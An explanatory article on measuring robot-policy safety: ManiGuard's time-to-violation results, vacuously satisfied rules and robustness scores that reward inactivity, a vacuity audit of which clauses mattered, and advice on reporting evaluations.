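ManiGuard gives each run only a pass or a fail. A policy that topples one cup gets the same verdict as one that topples ten, and a spill counts once the container has lost more than 15% of its liquid, however much follows. The one graded measure is the time of the first violation, which Peng and colleagues calculate as

(time of first violation − time of first contact) / (time limit − time of first contact)

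A result of 0% means the policy broke a rule as soon as it touched something. The table gives the median for three families.

| Policy | Cabinet | Stack | Jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, released | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| π0, released | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| SmolVLA, released | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned | 9% | 23% | 7% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 19% | 34% | 14% |
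| π0, fine-tuned | 26% | 27% | 23% |

The weak policies break a rule almost immediately, while the stronger ones get through the approach and fail partway through the task. An engineer can use this difference to decide where to look for the fault. The pattern is absent in the Dusty family, where even the two strongest policies have medians of 2% or less, possibly because touching the food is itself a violation.

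The measured timing of a violation depends on when the clock starts. In Cabinet, the released SmolVLA's violations came 40% of the way through when timed from the start of the run, but the figure was 0% when timed from first contact. The 40% figure makes the policy look as though it had worked safely for some time, when it had not yet touched anything.

A late violation is no milder than an early one, since a jar dropped at the end of a task still breaks. The median also covers only runs with a violation, so an engineer should read it together with the violation rate. A policy that fails early in one run out of a hundred is usually safer than one that fails late in half of its runs.

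### High scores for doing nothing

If a rule says that a jar must stay on the table until it is closed, a robot that never touches the jar satisfies the rule vacuously, meaning only because the situation the rule governs never arose. Counting how often the robot touches the jar exposes the most obvious cases. But a robot that touches the jar and never lifts it also hasn't shown that it would close the jar before lifting it.

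Robustness values can make the problem worse by scoring inactivity as a large safety margin. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of an arm that should push a bowl across a table without scraping the surface. Their formula is □((contact > 100) → (z > 0.25)), where "contact" is a sensor reading and z is the height of the arm's end above the table. The sensor reads about 20 when the arm touches nothing and more than 500 when it touches something.

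At each moment, the score is the larger of 100 minus the sensor reading and the height z minus 0.25. If the arm never touches anything, the first number stays at about 80, so the run scores about 80. Once the arm makes contact, the height determines the score, which is close to zero. Among the six policies tested, the one that most often failed to touch the bowl therefore had the most scores around 80.

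An average over these runs would be almost meaningless. The lowest possible score for a run with contact is −0.25, with the arm on the table, so a single run without contact could offset 320 such violations. Runs without contact need to be excluded when scoring the height rule, as the same researchers did when they measured how smoothly the arm approached the bowl.

A formula can also leave out cases that its author probably meant to include. As published, the acceleration rule in ROVER applies only when the turning rate is above 1, so sharp turns in the other direction, where the rate is negative, satisfy it vacuously. The TurtleBot rule on turning uses the absolute value, which covers both directions.

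### Auditing which clauses mattered

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* gives a test for whether a particular clause affected a successful run. Its main example is FrozenLake, a grid where the policy must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The audit adds a square called "act" and the clause □(act → ◇reset), which requires a later visit to a "reset" square after any visit to "act". Two eight-move routes reach the goal safely, one passing through both squares and the other avoiding "act". Both satisfy the specification and earn the same reward.

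To tell the two routes apart, the audit checks whether each run would still satisfy the specification if "reset" could never be true. The clause would then amount to "never visit act". The route that avoids "act" passes this stricter test, so it satisfies the original clause vacuously. The route through both squares fails the test, so it needed the visit to "reset" to satisfy the original clause. The vacuity score V is the share of a policy's successful runs that also pass the stricter test.

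A high V can have different causes, so the audit makes two comparisons. It first calculates the lowest V that any sufficiently successful policy could achieve in the environment. If even this minimum is high, the environment, not training, makes the clause irrelevant. It then compares the policy with other learned policies that have nearly the same task reward and probability of satisfying the specification.

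In FrozenLake, the audit covered 50 training runs for each of three rewards. The lowest possible V was zero, and the result depended on the reward.

| Reward | V compared with similar policies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only if the finished run satisfies the specification | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Also paid for progress towards satisfying it | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |
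| Ordinary task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |

Policies with equal success therefore exercised different parts of the specification, which their satisfaction rates alone would not have revealed. In a taxi task, every learned policy avoided the situation that triggers a maintenance visit, so the runs did not show whether any policy would make the visit. In a water-tank task, the physics forced the controller to keep switching modes, so the clauses on switching mattered regardless of which specification-based reward was used in training.

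The audit's recommendation to choose or retrain towards the policy that exercises the clause is debatable, because avoiding the trigger is often safer. A robot that stays away from a staircase is not worse than one that approaches it and stops in time. A high V means that nobody knows how the policy would respond if something else triggered the clause. Adding test scenes that force the trigger, which the audit also suggests, would provide evidence of that response without rewarding the policy for approaching hazards.

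The paper proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the policies can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. A policy that is certain to satisfy the full specification also satisfies any weaker one, so it is optimal for both training objectives. If the two training runs produce different policies, they may have found different optimal solutions. The audit also examined 173 published specifications, in which 4,526 parts of formulas were candidates for such an experiment. Only 631 passed basic checks, such as whether the weakened formula still required anything. A better-designed experiment, in which one objective required a visit to "act" and the other forbade it, did show a clear influence on training.

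All the environments were small enough for exact calculation. For a robot arm, an evaluator would have to estimate V from recorded runs, which needs no access to the policy. The lowest possible V is harder to obtain, because it depends on what other policies could do in the same environment.

### What an evaluation should report

The released SmolVLA kept the safety rule in 75 of 78 runs (96%) in the standard Dusty scenes. The published counts show that it touched a task object in only 24 runs and broke the rule in three of those 24. The other 54 runs provide no evidence about how it handles food.

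For each rule, an evaluator could therefore publish the number of runs in which the rule's condition arose, the number of violations among them, and the full list of their scores. The first number is the right sample size for the statistics. If a condition arises in 5 of 100 runs and the policy never breaks the rule, only those 5 runs count as evidence, and at 95% confidence they cannot exclude a violation rate of 45%. The evaluator can address this by running more scenes that trigger the condition and reporting them separately, since they do not reflect how often it arises in normal use.

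Kress-Gazit and colleagues also give advice on how to run the tests. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip over the empty cup, and they disagreed about whether it had succeeded. They recommend writing detailed criteria in advance and having someone who didn't write them judge the runs. They also suggest alternating between policies without telling the judge which one is running, and using image overlays to place objects in the same starting positions.

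Their other proposal is to answer a list of yes-or-no questions about every run. One policy for flipping and serving a pancake completed the task in 4 of 23 runs, but the answers showed that it flipped the pancake in all 23 and usually failed when picking it up. "Did the robot lift the jar?" would be just as easy to answer, and would separate the runs that tested the jar rule from those that did not.
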